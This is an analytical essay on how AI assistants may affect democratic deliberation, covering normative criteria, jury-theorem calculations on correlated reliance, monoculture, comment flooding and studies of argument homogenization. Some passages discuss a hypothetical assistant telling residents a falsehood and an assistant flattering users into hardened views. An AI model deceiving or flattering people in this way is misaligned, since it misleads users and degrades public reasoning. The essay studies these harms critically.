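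Dryzek's ordering shows an evaluator what matters most in the end, but it is hard to apply to a product. Shared norms change slowly and for many reasons, and his verdicts on his own examples are broad historical judgments. He concedes that forums are easy to design and systems are possible, but that nobody can easily design a polity. In practice, his ordering supports making changes at the level of the assistant and the council while watching for signs that those changes are damaging something larger.

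### A false answer that starts a useful debate

Suppose an assistant falsely tells hundreds of residents that the developer abandoned its last two projects. The furious residents fill the town hall, the developer publishes its full record to clear its name, and people end up better informed about the scheme. Does this outcome excuse the assistant's false answer?

| Version of the theory | Does it forbid the answer? |
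|---|---|
| Goodin's distributed deliberation | No, if the final decision still reflects the relevant reasons |
| Dryzek's 2010 test of systemic effects | Not by itself, though he also wants public justification |
| The 2012 essay | It counts against the assistant, but nothing fixes how much |
| Thompson's rule | Yes, unless the public has examined the practice and accepted it |
| Deliberative minimum | Yes, if anyone gives or keeps the answer knowing it to be false |
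| Deliberative stance | Not clearly |
| Dryzek's polity | Yes, if it damages the norms people use to settle what is true |

The deliberative minimum gives the clearest prohibition. It rules out deceiving residents to improve their debate, because that is using them, and a company with a popular product can hardly claim Fung's exception for the oppressed. An honest mistake doesn't violate the minimum, because it shows no disrespect, but a developer would violate it if it found the mistake and left it in place to keep the meetings lively.

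Dryzek argues that "merchants of doubt" could flourish even among citizens who took the deliberative stance and sincerely weighed each other's reasons. He takes the phrase from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who studied campaigns to deny that smoking causes cancer and that burning fossil fuels changes the climate. The campaigners only had to create the appearance of a debate where the science was already clear, and news organisations committed to balance gave them equal time. This damaged the shared understanding of which beliefs were open to reasonable doubt, and Dryzek thinks we need to look at the whole polity to see that harm.

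The case also has a factual weakness. The 2012 essay suggests, in discussing partisan media, that rivals will usually expose serious falsehoods because each side watches for the other's mistakes. Dryzek replies that it took several decades to defeat the merchants of doubt on smoking. Assistants make this optimism even harder to defend, because a newspaper's rivals can read it, but the developer in the example can't read hundreds of private chats. The useful debate began only because residents repeated the claim in public.

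Owen and Smith also insist that defenders of a bad act show that it did better than a more deliberative alternative would have, not just that it had good effects. The assistant could have told residents, truthfully, that the developer's record was worth asking about and where to look. If that would also have brought people to the town hall, the false answer has no defence even on the most forgiving version of the theory.

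Whether a biased reply is wrong depends on what the user asked for. The one-sided letter the stallholder asked for wrongs no one, because she and the council both understand what an objection letter is. But a one-sided reply to someone who asked for a neutral explanation deceives that person, and most of the stricter tests would forbid it for the same reason they forbid the false answer.

### What kind of thing is being judged?

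Some of this disagreement arises because theorists have not settled what a deliberative system is. In *What is a deliberative system?*, Bevir and Chan (2021) find two incompatible answers implicit in the literature. On the functionalist view, a system has its own goals and logic regardless of what the people in it intend, while on the interpretive view it exists only through those people's beliefs and actions. Bevir and Chan argue that theorists must choose between these views before they can say where a system ends or justify their criteria for evaluating it.

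The choice affects what an evaluator would study. A functionalist could treat the assistant as part of the system because of what it does, and compare what goes in with what comes out. An interpretivist would ask what people take themselves to be doing when they use it, including whether the stallholder regards the letter as her own words and whether the officer believes that a person meant it. If officers start to discount fluent letters because they suspect a machine wrote them, a tool that improves every letter could leave residents with less influence, and a comparison of texts would miss this. Ercan, Hendriks and Boswell, in *Studying public deliberation after the systemic turn*, argue that interpretive research is crucial to this kind of study. *Deliberative ecologies* warns that talk of systems tempts theorists into linear accounts of politics.

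An evaluator can state each criterion as a change in what people do, know or can get others to consider, and check how those people understand the change, without first settling the philosophical question. The functionalist idea that causes trouble, and that Owen and Smith attack, is that a benefit to the system can justify whatever produced it.

### Theorists who would measure something else

Aggregative theorists, who value democracy mainly as a way of adding up preferences, would find much of this irrelevant. According to *The epistemology of deliberative democracy*, the main difference is that deliberative theorists think discussion's power to change preferences and beliefs is crucial to the legitimacy of decisions, while aggregative theorists do not. An aggregative theorist would ask whether the assistant helped residents express the preferences they already had, and whether the council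 counted those preferences correctly.

Aggregative theory has precise standards for this. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only method of choosing between two options that meets four conditions: it accepts any combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively when someone switches sides. An evaluator could borrow these conditions to test the officer's summarising tool. For example, swapping the names on the comments should change nothing, and turning an objection into a letter of support should never make the flats look less popular. A tool could pass every such test and still leave out the step-free path, because four comments in seven hundred barely affect the totals.

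Agonists, who think that conflict is a permanent and healthy part of democracy, would worry about an assistant that made everything sound reasonable. Chantal Mouffe, the best known of them, wants politics to turn enemies into adversaries without pretending that they agree. Dryzek describes Bonnie Honig's regret that supporters of abortion rights stopped fighting after they won in *Roe v. Wade*, leaving their opponents unchallenged. Once the committee has approved the flats, an agonist would check whether residents who ask the assistant about the decision learn how to keep contesting it, or only why it was sensible. Dryzek accepts that continued contestation has value but points out that tobacco companies also benefited from keeping a question open indefinitely.

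Mark Warren, who also co-wrote the 2012 essay, has since argued that theorists should start from the problems a democracy has to solve instead of from one favoured practice. *Deliberative Democracy, More than Deliberation* describes the "intellectual gymnastics" of theorists who, to credit protests and strikes, have to show that these somehow make the system more deliberative. Warren's approach fits Owen and Smith's second alternative. It is also useful for deciding the scope of an evaluation. An assistant that helps people to vote or organise a strike may be good for democracy without improving deliberation, and evaluators can record the two effects separately.

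### The criteria that survive

The objections rule out three measures: the total number of perspectives, the average level of respect, and any benefit that someone discovers afterwards and uses as an excuse. The narrower criteria that remain all require comparing the assistant with what people would otherwise have used and with the best alternative the town could realistically adopt.

| Criterion | Evidence for the assistant | Evidence against it |
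|---|---|---|
| Relevant considerations reach decision-makers and get a response | The committee answers more distinct points, including rare ones | Points that residents raised disappear on the way, or arrive and get no answer |
| Translation preserves people's reasons | Residents recognise their own case in what officials read | The summary changes the reason or how strongly they hold it |
| Every group keeps its standing | Opponents describe each group's case more fairly | One group's treatment gets worse, whatever the average does |
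| Gains in ability are shared | People with little time or schooling gain at least as much as others | The gap in who can make a case widens |
| Citizens still reason with one another | Users take what they learn to neighbours and meetings | Talk with the assistant replaces talk with people who disagree |
| The parts can correct one another | A newspaper or an officer catches an assistant's error | The same error passes through letters, news and summaries |
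| Each answer is honest and the practice is open to challenge | People know how the assistant treats public questions and can get it changed | The assistant misleads users, or works in ways that depend on nobody finding out |

An evaluator could weigh the first six criteria against one another, but none of them can justify dishonesty, which the last row rules out. Owen and Smith offer a priority rule for some of the other conflicts. When an arrangement would raise the overall ability to deliberate but spread it less equally, equality comes first unless the public decides otherwise, and the people who would lose out should have something like a qualified veto over that decision. If summaries helped the committee but repeatedly worked badly for residents with poor written English, those residents would have a special say in whether the council kept using the summaries.

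## How can acceptable answers add up to a worse public debate?

A town can fail most of those criteria even if every answer its residents get is accurate, polite and useful. An old theorem about voting shows how this could happen, and the numbers involved are small enough to check.

### A hundred and one voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) gives the usual modern statement. It assumes that an odd number of people choose by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and nobody's judgment depends on anyone else's. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

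Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the market would keep most of its customers if the flats went ahead, and each of them would be right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

$$P = \sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

Now suppose all 101 voters ask the same assistant, which is right 80 percent of the time, and vote as it suggests. Each voter's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98 to 80 percent because every vote now follows the same answer. A grader who checked the replies one by one would see only the improvement in individual accuracy.

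The damage starts well before everyone follows the assistant. Suppose 20 residents follow it and the other 81 think for themselves. When the assistant is right, a majority needs only 31 correct votes from the other 81 residents, and it almost always gets them. When the assistant is wrong, all 51 correct votes must come from those residents. They average about 49, so they reach 51 about a third of the time. The majority is therefore right about 87 percent of the time (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.33).

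| Residents who follow the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 20 | 87% |
| 30 | 81% |
| 101 | 80% |

In Karge's version, each voter follows an "opinion leader" with some probability. In a large enough electorate, the majority still gets the right answer, however bad the leader is, as long as that probability is below Δ/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the gap between a voter's chances of picking the right and the wrong option. If those chances are 60 and 40 percent, Δ is 0.2 and the limit is one in six, or about 17 of the 101 residents. At that limit, if the leader is no more accurate than the voters, the correlation between any two votes is only about 0.03, which would be very hard to notice from outside. Far more than one in six Americans consult assistants about politics, but they don't necessarily vote the way the assistants suggest.

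The example rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the question has a right answer, which "should the town build the flats?" may not, that followers copy the assistant without checking, and that everyone else errs independently. The last assumption is the least realistic, since residents read the same newspaper and talk to each other. If they had all been following a newspaper that was right 70 percent of the time, switching to the assistant would be an improvement.

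The town also does better by following the assistant if each resident alone would be right less than about 54 percent of the time. Small groups can benefit too. A committee of fifteen people who are each right 60 percent of the time has a 79 percent chance of a correct majority, so it would gain slightly by following the assistant. The best assistant would make residents better judges without making up their minds for them. If it raised each resident's accuracy from 60 to 65 percent and their errors stayed independent, the majority would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

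### Shared errors and shared framing

*Algorithmic monoculture* occurs when many people or organisations rely on the same model, or on models that fail in the same places. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. For example, if ten employers screen applicants with the same software, all ten reject anyone it wrongly scores too low.

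Using several assistants would help if they made different mistakes. If residents were split evenly among nine assistants, each right 80 percent of the time and making errors independently of the others, the majority would again be right 98 percent of the time. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

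Part of that 0.77 arises because Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who hedged near 50 percent on everything, for different reasons, would both be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that saying models agree "too much" requires deciding how much agreement to expect, and that hard questions will fool many models anyway. Spiro's result is good evidence that the three models were far from independent, but weaker evidence of how far. Spiro also did not detect the models' biases spreading to human forecasters, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

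When assistants' errors are correlated, people also lose a warning sign, because the assistants are less likely to disagree when one of them is wrong. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.5, all 14 are wrong more than once in a hundred. A resident who checks an answer with several assistants may therefore have much weaker evidence for it than their agreement suggests to her.

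An experiment with AI agents isolates the effect of giving everyone the same cue. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources and could finish all eight of their jobs only if they split their requests suitably. When all nine agents saw the same number as a cue, none of the 24 groups running one model finished, because the members reacted alike. When the same numbers were redistributed so that each member of a group saw a different one, nine groups finished. The overall split of requests hardly changed, so an average over individual agents would have missed the difference. An average over individual answers would miss this kind of group effect in the same way.

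Public debate can lose variety even when nobody is wrong about a fact. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026 by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, presents this as the main concern about shared models. The training that makes models safe and helpful also steers them towards uncontroversial ways of describing issues. People use those models to draft letters, summarise issues and work out what they think, so the same few descriptions of a problem turn up everywhere. In the market dispute, assistants might present the question to everyone as a choice between homes and parking. That description is fair, but hardly anyone would then ask whether the council should sell the land at all.

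The draft draws on older media research, which found that the media mostly influence which issues people think about and how they describe those issues, and convert few people outright. It does not predict that everyone will end up with one ideology. The epistemic function suffers because fewer considerations reach the committee, and the democratic function suffers too if the missing considerations mattered mostly to a minority.

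Competition might correct some of this, since companies that want models to make scientific discoveries need them to produce unusual ideas. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that, but doubt that competition will help much in government communications, legal work or everyday conversation, where people often prefer a safe, consistent answer. Finding out how far assistants have narrowed people's arguments requires measurement.

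### Agreement in private

People's positions can move further apart even as their arguments become more alike. Suppose the stallholder tells her assistant that the council has never cared about the market. The reply is sympathetic, mentions two real grievances and contains nothing false. The assistant remembers the conversation, so when she asks about the parking survey a week later, it presents the survey as another example of neglect. After several months, her assistant has repeatedly supported her view without seriously challenging it, and the young man's assistant has been just as supportive of him. When the two meet at a public meeting, she assumes he is asking his questions in bad faith.

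Sycophantic replies to people who disagree mainly damage the ethical function of public deliberation, because each person finds it harder to see the other as someone with reasons. A grader who read only one of these replies might find little or no sycophancy in it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that was too flattering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider this a partial fix because users' approval still shapes training.

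The same draft lists three conditions that would have to hold for this to become a problem for a whole society. Assistants would have to replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, memory and personalisation would have to be common, and companies would have to gain more from keeping users than from correcting them. Memory is already common in the big products. The other two conditions are less certain, and similar fears about "filter bubbles" on social media turned out to be exaggerated. If the stallholder used to discuss the council only with other stallholders, even a rather sycophantic assistant might be the most balanced source she has.

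### More letters than anyone can read

Writing to a council used to take an evening, which kept the number of letters near what officials could read. With an assistant, it takes a few minutes. Suppose our planning officer has fifteen hours to read 700 letters, or about 77 seconds for each. If assistants raise the number to 3,500, each letter gets about 15 seconds, even though every one comes from a real resident and makes a legitimate point.

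Once this starts, each resident has a reason to send more letters, because doing so improves their chance of being noticed. If everyone does it, the channel slows down for all of them. Officials may then demand longer forms or charge for faster handling. These measures favour people with time and money, so a tool that made it easier to take part could end up making it harder for those who had most to gain, which would damage the democratic function. Councils can use AI to sort the letters, but the AI then largely determines who gets a hearing.

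Paperwork could overwhelm public offices even before chatbots existed. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Those activists had to organise, but thousands of people using AI assistants could create the same load without coordinating.

Journalists and fact-checkers have a similar problem, because producing plausible material is now much quicker than checking it. To correct a claim, they have to find its many versions, trace where they came from, write a reply and get people to see it. Even true and honest material takes time to check, and public debate serves its epistemic function less well if the checking finishes after the vote.

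Even if the number of letters stays the same, officials may learn less from them about the people who wrote them. Officials used to be able to infer from a clear, well-organised letter that the writer cared enough to spend an evening on it and probably knew something about the issue. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues imagine a comment process with perfect identity checks, so that every submission comes from a real person. If assistants write most of the text, good prose no longer shows how much someone knows or cares. Officials can then misread the public even if every letter is proper, because the stallholder whose living depends on the decision sounds just like someone who clicked a button out of mild curiosity.

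But fluent writing also reflected schooling, free time and confidence in English, so it was never a fair measure of how much people care. Officials who relied on it were probably already underrating some of the residents most affected. Losing fluency as a signal may help those residents, provided the council finds a better way to learn how strongly people feel, such as asking them what they would lose.

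### What people stop doing

The young man who read the AI-written paragraph about the site didn't need to open the local paper's article, which was convenient for him. But if most readers do the same, the paper loses subscribers and advertising, and next year nobody looks into the developer's record. Forums can decline in a similar way. A resident who gets a good answer in private doesn't post the question in public, so nobody else sees or corrects the answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that as AI-written posts fill a forum, people become less sure that they are talking to humans, which makes it harder for them to disagree productively.

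Both losses eventually affect the assistants too, because they depend on what reporters and residents publish. The damage to the epistemic function is slow, and the assistants' answers might stay good for years after the reporting stopped, so an evaluator would have to look for the damage in visits, posts and newsroom budgets.

People may also get out of practice at reasoning. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) distinguishes assisted offloading, in which the user works through reasons that the assistant supplies, from automated offloading, in which the user takes little part in forming the belief. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that reliability is itself a threat, because the more often an assistant is right, the less reason anyone has to find out why. In the voting example, suppose years of reliance lowered residents' own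 accuracy from 60 to 54 percent. An independent vote would then do no better than copying the assistant. A study that began at that point would find the assistant harmless, even though reliance on it had caused the decline.

The evidence on whether using AI weakens people's own thinking is mixed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials in which people who had used AI gave up sooner and did worse when they had to work without it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says nobody has yet established whether conversational AI causes people to hand over their thinking in the long run. A short trial can show that people rely on a tool while they have it, but it can't show that a town's residents will be worse at judging planning applications in ten years.

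Finally, text that assistants write today may become training data for the next models, and models tend to produce less varied text than they learned from. If each generation kept 90 percent of the variety in its training text and wrote all the training text for the next, 59 percent of the original variety would remain after five generations. Developers can add human writing and filter out machine text, so the actual decline could be much slower. But rare arguments, such as the one about the step-free path, would probably disappear first.

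Errors can circulate in the same way. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that finds an invented story about a company's collapse on social media and includes it in a market report, which other systems then repeat. A reader would find several reports of the collapse, all based on the same invented story.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that AI systems may change the preferences and values that people later use to judge them. If residents come to expect every letter to sound like an assistant's, graders from the same town may start to prefer letters that sound that way.

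### How three papers sort the risks

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues list seven ways AI could weaken democratic institutions and sort them by how they relate to alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Relation to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Public debate draws on fewer ways of describing problems | Caused by it |
| Belief reinforcement | Private conversations harden the views people already hold | Caused by it |
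| Congested bureaucracy | Officials receive more than they can read | Independent of it |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content appears faster than anyone can check it | Independent of it |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about | Worsened by its limits |
| Normative centralization | Governments that buy a model import its developer's values | Caused by it |
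| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens' work and cooperation | Independent of it |

The sorting is useful because it suggests who could fix each problem. A developer can train a model to flatter less, but even a perfect model would make it easy to write to the council. The first row seems too simple, though, because in the voting example the assistant gives everyone its honest best answer and the townspeople's errors still stop being independent. Training that narrows a model's replies makes this worse, but any popular assistant that answered consistently would cause it to some extent.

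The draft holds that all seven are already visible to some degree. But several of its examples involve deliberate deception, such as the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary. These examples show that political content has become cheap to produce, but they are poor evidence that honest, acceptable answers do the same damage.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) groups the dangers under persuasion and manipulation, cognitive offloading, and feedback loops. It starts from how people form beliefs, so it focuses more on users' reasoning than on the messages officials receive. Yang and colleagues say that feedback loops between people and AI are already making ideas more alike, and may also split people into separate camps. They also think AI could improve collective reasoning more than any earlier tool, although not by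 default. The two papers broadly agree, but they are not fully independent, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is an author of both.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, are more cautious. They think safety research neglects harms that build up through repeated use. These harms involve no single dramatic event, take a long time to measure, and have causes that are hard to separate from everything else in people's lives. But they treat the mechanisms behind these harms as something to investigate, and insist that a change in someone's beliefs is not a harm in itself. An evaluator has to say in advance what would count as a bad outcome, then show that the assistant contributed to it.

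This seems the right way to treat the chains described above. Most of their links are plausible, and some have experimental support, but nobody has traced a whole chain from the answers to a worse public decision.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

The closest thing to a complete test is a simulation. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave AI agents 77 tasks in which several people wanted a share of something limited, such as computing time, a clinic's appointments or a group food order. Either one agent served everyone, or each person had their own agent and the agents could usually message each other. The separate agents generally did worse. When they shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single agent. In the group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured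 one person's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Each agent could be doing a reasonable job for its own user while this happened. In the group orders, the request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only about half to two-thirds of cases. When the researchers reran failed orders with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of Opus 5's orders came out right, compared with 46 percent when they reran them without the block.

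This differs from the voting example, in which one shared adviser made the town worse off. A vote on a factual question benefits from independent errors, while people sharing a budget have to fit their plans together. Public deliberation needs both independence and coordination, so neither one assistant for the whole town nor a separate one for every resident is clearly better.

The gap also depended on the agents' instructions. In the clinic, better instructions raised the success rate of teams of Opus 5 agents from about 70 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. The study measured how well agents completed tasks and involved no citizens or debate about what the town should want. A single agent that handled every resident's planning concerns might coordinate them very well, but whoever controlled it would have the kind of power that counts as institutional domination in the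 theory.

### What pushes the other way

The harms described above have to be weighed against benefits that also build up across many users. Most obviously, more people can take part. Public consultations have long favoured organised groups with money and staff, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge. The effort of writing a letter kept the officer's workload manageable, but it also kept out the carer who never had a free evening. If 300 of the extra letters come from people like her, the committee may learn things that the earlier letters didn't contain.

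Assistants can also narrow the gap between residents and experts. Marchal and colleagues describe an agent that explains a professional's jargon, checks their advice for conflicts of interest and suggests questions to ask. The developer in our example can afford a traffic consultant. With an assistant, the traders could at least find out which assumption in the consultant's report matters most and ask about it at the meeting, which could serve the epistemic function better than hundreds of letters.

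The same personalisation that makes flattery effective could make opposing reasons easier to understand. Many people rarely hear a patient, well-informed case for the other side. An assistant that knows what the stallholder values could explain the young man's case in those terms, by saying that he wants to stay in the town where he grew up, as she did. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an agent could also play devil's advocate when a group agrees too quickly.

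*Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) argues that an AI that asks for reasons can strengthen students' sense of responsibility for what they believe, while one that gives finished answers can weaken it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends offering several options instead of one, and adding enough friction to keep people thinking. But users may prefer an assistant that just answers.

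Institutions can change too. A council can replace its open comment box with a platform where residents vote on each other's statements, so that sending the same point fifty times gains nothing. Or it can pick a panel of residents at random, which is much harder to flood. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan responded in 2024 to fake advertisements impersonating public figures. Taiwan brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. A law followed with support from several parties, and such advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year.

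Audrey Tang, who co-wrote the draft, was Taiwan's digital minister when the assembly met. The fall presumably owes more to the law's penalties than to how citizens discussed it. Still, the case shows that AI can help a public body hear from hundreds of people quickly without simply counting their letters.

Optimists about adaptation point out that societies learned to live with the printing press and the internet. According to the draft, however, institutions may now have years instead of decades to adapt, and the same changes may weaken their ability to respond. How serious this is depends on what fails first. A council can redesign its comment form within months, but it can't easily bring back a local newspaper that has closed.

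## Do assistants narrow the range of arguments people make?

When many people ask about the same public question, language models offer them a much narrower set of arguments than a group of human writers produces. People who use assistants may not make fewer arguments as a result, because they may add to what they get, change it or ignore it. In experiments with people, the loss of variety is smaller, and in one experiment variety increased.

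### What models write

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 1,500 essays by human writers with more than 23,000 by language models. The human essays came from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times series in which invited writers answered the same question in about 350 words each, and from 61 forums in the Boston Review, where replies ran to about 1,150 words. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax answered the same questions under three conditions. In the first, they received only the question. In the second, the researchers asked for a batch of essays that differed as much as possible. In the third, the model received a sketch of one of the human writers, with that person's main argument, background and tone, and wrote an essay from their point of view.

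Another Google model extracted the main argument and the supporting arguments from each essay, then judged whether any two in the same debate substantially overlapped. An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other in its group. Larger groups give every argument more chances of a match, so Kim and colleagues calculated the unique rate for samples of a fixed size m:

$$\text{unique rate} = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n}{n}, \qquad p_i = \binom{n-1-k_i}{m-1} \Big/ \binom{n-1}{m-1}$$

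Here n is the number of arguments in the group, kᵢ is the number of other arguments that overlap with argument i, and pᵢ is the chance that none of them appears with argument i in a random sample of m arguments.

Suppose the council has five letters about the flats. Three say the flats will bring down rents, one is about parking, and one is about the step-free path. If the sample contains all five, two of the five arguments are unique, so the rate is 40 percent. In random samples of three, the parking and path letters are still always unique, and a letter about rents is unique when neither of the other two rent letters is in the sample, which happens one time in six. The rate is then (3 × 1/6 + 2) / 5, or 50 percent.

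For main arguments, Kim and colleagues used samples of at most five. The table gives the results when the models saw only the question.

| Unique rate | Human writers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

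One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically answered that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously trying to keep everything sterile. Two of the nine human writers argued the same, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness vary between cultures. The models' arguments were sensible, and 77 percent of those in the New York Times debates matched something a human writer had said.

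The New York Times figures for supporting arguments come from 16 debates in which several human writers and all five models made the same main argument. Even then, the people supported it in more varied ways than the models did. They tended to cite particular cases, such as Hurricane Sandy, or specific measures, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic, while the models more often relied on general principles and unnamed research.

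Asking for variety raised the unique rate for main arguments considerably, to between 45 percent (GPT) and 82 percent (Gemini), compared with 62 percent when all human writers are counted. But much of the new material was unlike anything the human writers had said, and a typical model still covered only about half of their distinct arguments. All five models together covered 74 percent, including 98 percent of the arguments made by several people but only 68 percent of those made by one person. A resident who asks for ten different arguments will therefore get more variety, but is most likely to miss the points that only one neighbour would have thought of.

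Training may add to the problem. Kim and colleagues ran six automatic evaluators, including reward models trained on human preferences, on essays from the same debates. All six tended to prefer essays whose main argument someone else had also made, usually in 60 to 75 percent of debates. When a human essay and a model's essay made the same main argument, five of the six preferred the model's essay in at least 89 percent of debates. Common arguments may often be better, so this doesn't prove that the evaluators are biased. Still, training a model to match their preferences would probably push it further towards common arguments.

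### How fair is the comparison?

The gap between 65.3 and 3.4 percent is probably larger than the one a town would notice, because editors chose the human writers. An editor who has already invited someone to make one argument usually wants a different one from the next contributor.

Each model wrote as many New York Times essays as there were human writers, but Kim and colleagues kept only one typical main argument per model. Suppose every model argues about rents in 60 percent of its essays, about parking in 20 percent, and about the path in 20 percent. The typical argument is always rents, so the five models score zero for variety, while five essays picked at random would score about 18 percent. Residents would receive something more like the random essays, so 3.4 percent underestimates how varied the replies they get would be.

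The condition with sketches of the human writers avoids both problems. In the 16 debates with a shared main argument, each model wrote on behalf of several people. On average, 18.4 percent of the supporting arguments were unique across the essays one model wrote, compared with 41.0 percent in what those people had written themselves. But the sketches left out the writers' own supporting reasons. A stallholder who tells her assistant about her mother and her regular customers should get back a more distinctive letter than one who says only that she sells cheese and opposes the flats.

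The results seem to depend less on using a model to judge overlap than on how much overlap the researchers counted as a match. Two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of main arguments by hand, and the model agreed with each of them 93 percent of the time about whether a pair substantially overlapped. But if only equivalent supporting arguments count as matches, the share counted as unique in the New York Times data rises to 94.9 percent for people and 60.6 percent for models. The models still repeat one another more than people do, but most of their supporting arguments now count as unique.

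To judge whether assistants narrow the range of arguments, it would help to know how varied ordinary people's arguments are without them. Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020), in *From Arguments to Key Points*, studied about 7,000 short arguments that crowd workers had written on 28 controversial topics. A professional debater who had not seen the arguments wrote up to seven key points for each side of each topic. These points covered 72.5 percent of the arguments, and fewer than 5 percent clearly matched none of them, so an expert can predict most of what a crowd will say.

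A small sample of arguments can look more varied than a larger sample from the same crowd. For a proposal to ban homeschooling, Bar-Haim and colleagues list ten key points and how many arguments made each, from 61 about social skills to 7 about parents being able to give more attention. In random samples of five arguments, about 58 percent make a point that no other argument in the sample makes. That share falls to 14 percent in samples of twenty and to zero across all 220 arguments.

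These are short arguments rather than essays, so the 58 percent is only a rough guide to how ordinary people would do in the test Kim and colleagues ran, but it suggests they would score far above the models' 3.4 percent. It also shows why a rate from groups of five should not be applied to a council that receives seven hundred letters. Nearly every argument has a match among that many letters, so it is more useful to count the different arguments and check whether the rare ones are present.

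*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) asked models how 558 proposed US federal regulations should change, then compared the replies with public comments from individuals, companies, unions and other groups. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' claims matched a claim that any commenter had made. The models' claims covered nearly the whole proposal, while people concentrated on fewer than half of its provisions. About 5 percent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of people's claims, and the models hardly ever argued from experience.

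The test covered models from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, so newer ones may do better. It also measures how closely models match people, not how much the models repeat one another. But its baseline includes people no editor invited, and the models still missed much of what those people cared about.

### What people write after using an assistant

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment in which some writers were given story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative and better written, but the stories were more alike than those by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains from the tool while the group produces a narrower range of work. Many later studies have looked for the same pattern.

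Later experiments suggest that an assistant's effect depends on which part of the work it does. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had native and non-native English speakers write metaphors, each with a short explanation. Some writers worked alone, some received AI suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and some came up with their own metaphor before the AI helped explain it. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others, with higher scores meaning more alike.

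| Similarity of metaphors | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors than the native speakers. That advantage almost disappeared when the AI supplied the ideas, but remained when it only helped with the explanations. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the measurement, the work of people who had help only with explanations was more alike than the work of people without AI, too.

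When an assistant polishes a text, a metaphor can stay distinctive while its explanation becomes generic. In a letter to the council, the explanation contains the reasons, so it is risky to assume that polishing is harmless in public debate.

Only a few of these experiments involve arguments. In Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues' *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), 247 people each wrote an argumentative and a creative essay. The average similarity between ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant, and 0.737 with two assistants that had different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking the evidence. Essay quality improved with either one or two assistants. The two assistants were also different models, so it is unclear whether the roles or the mix of models preserved the variety. The difference between one assistant and two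 could also be due to chance.

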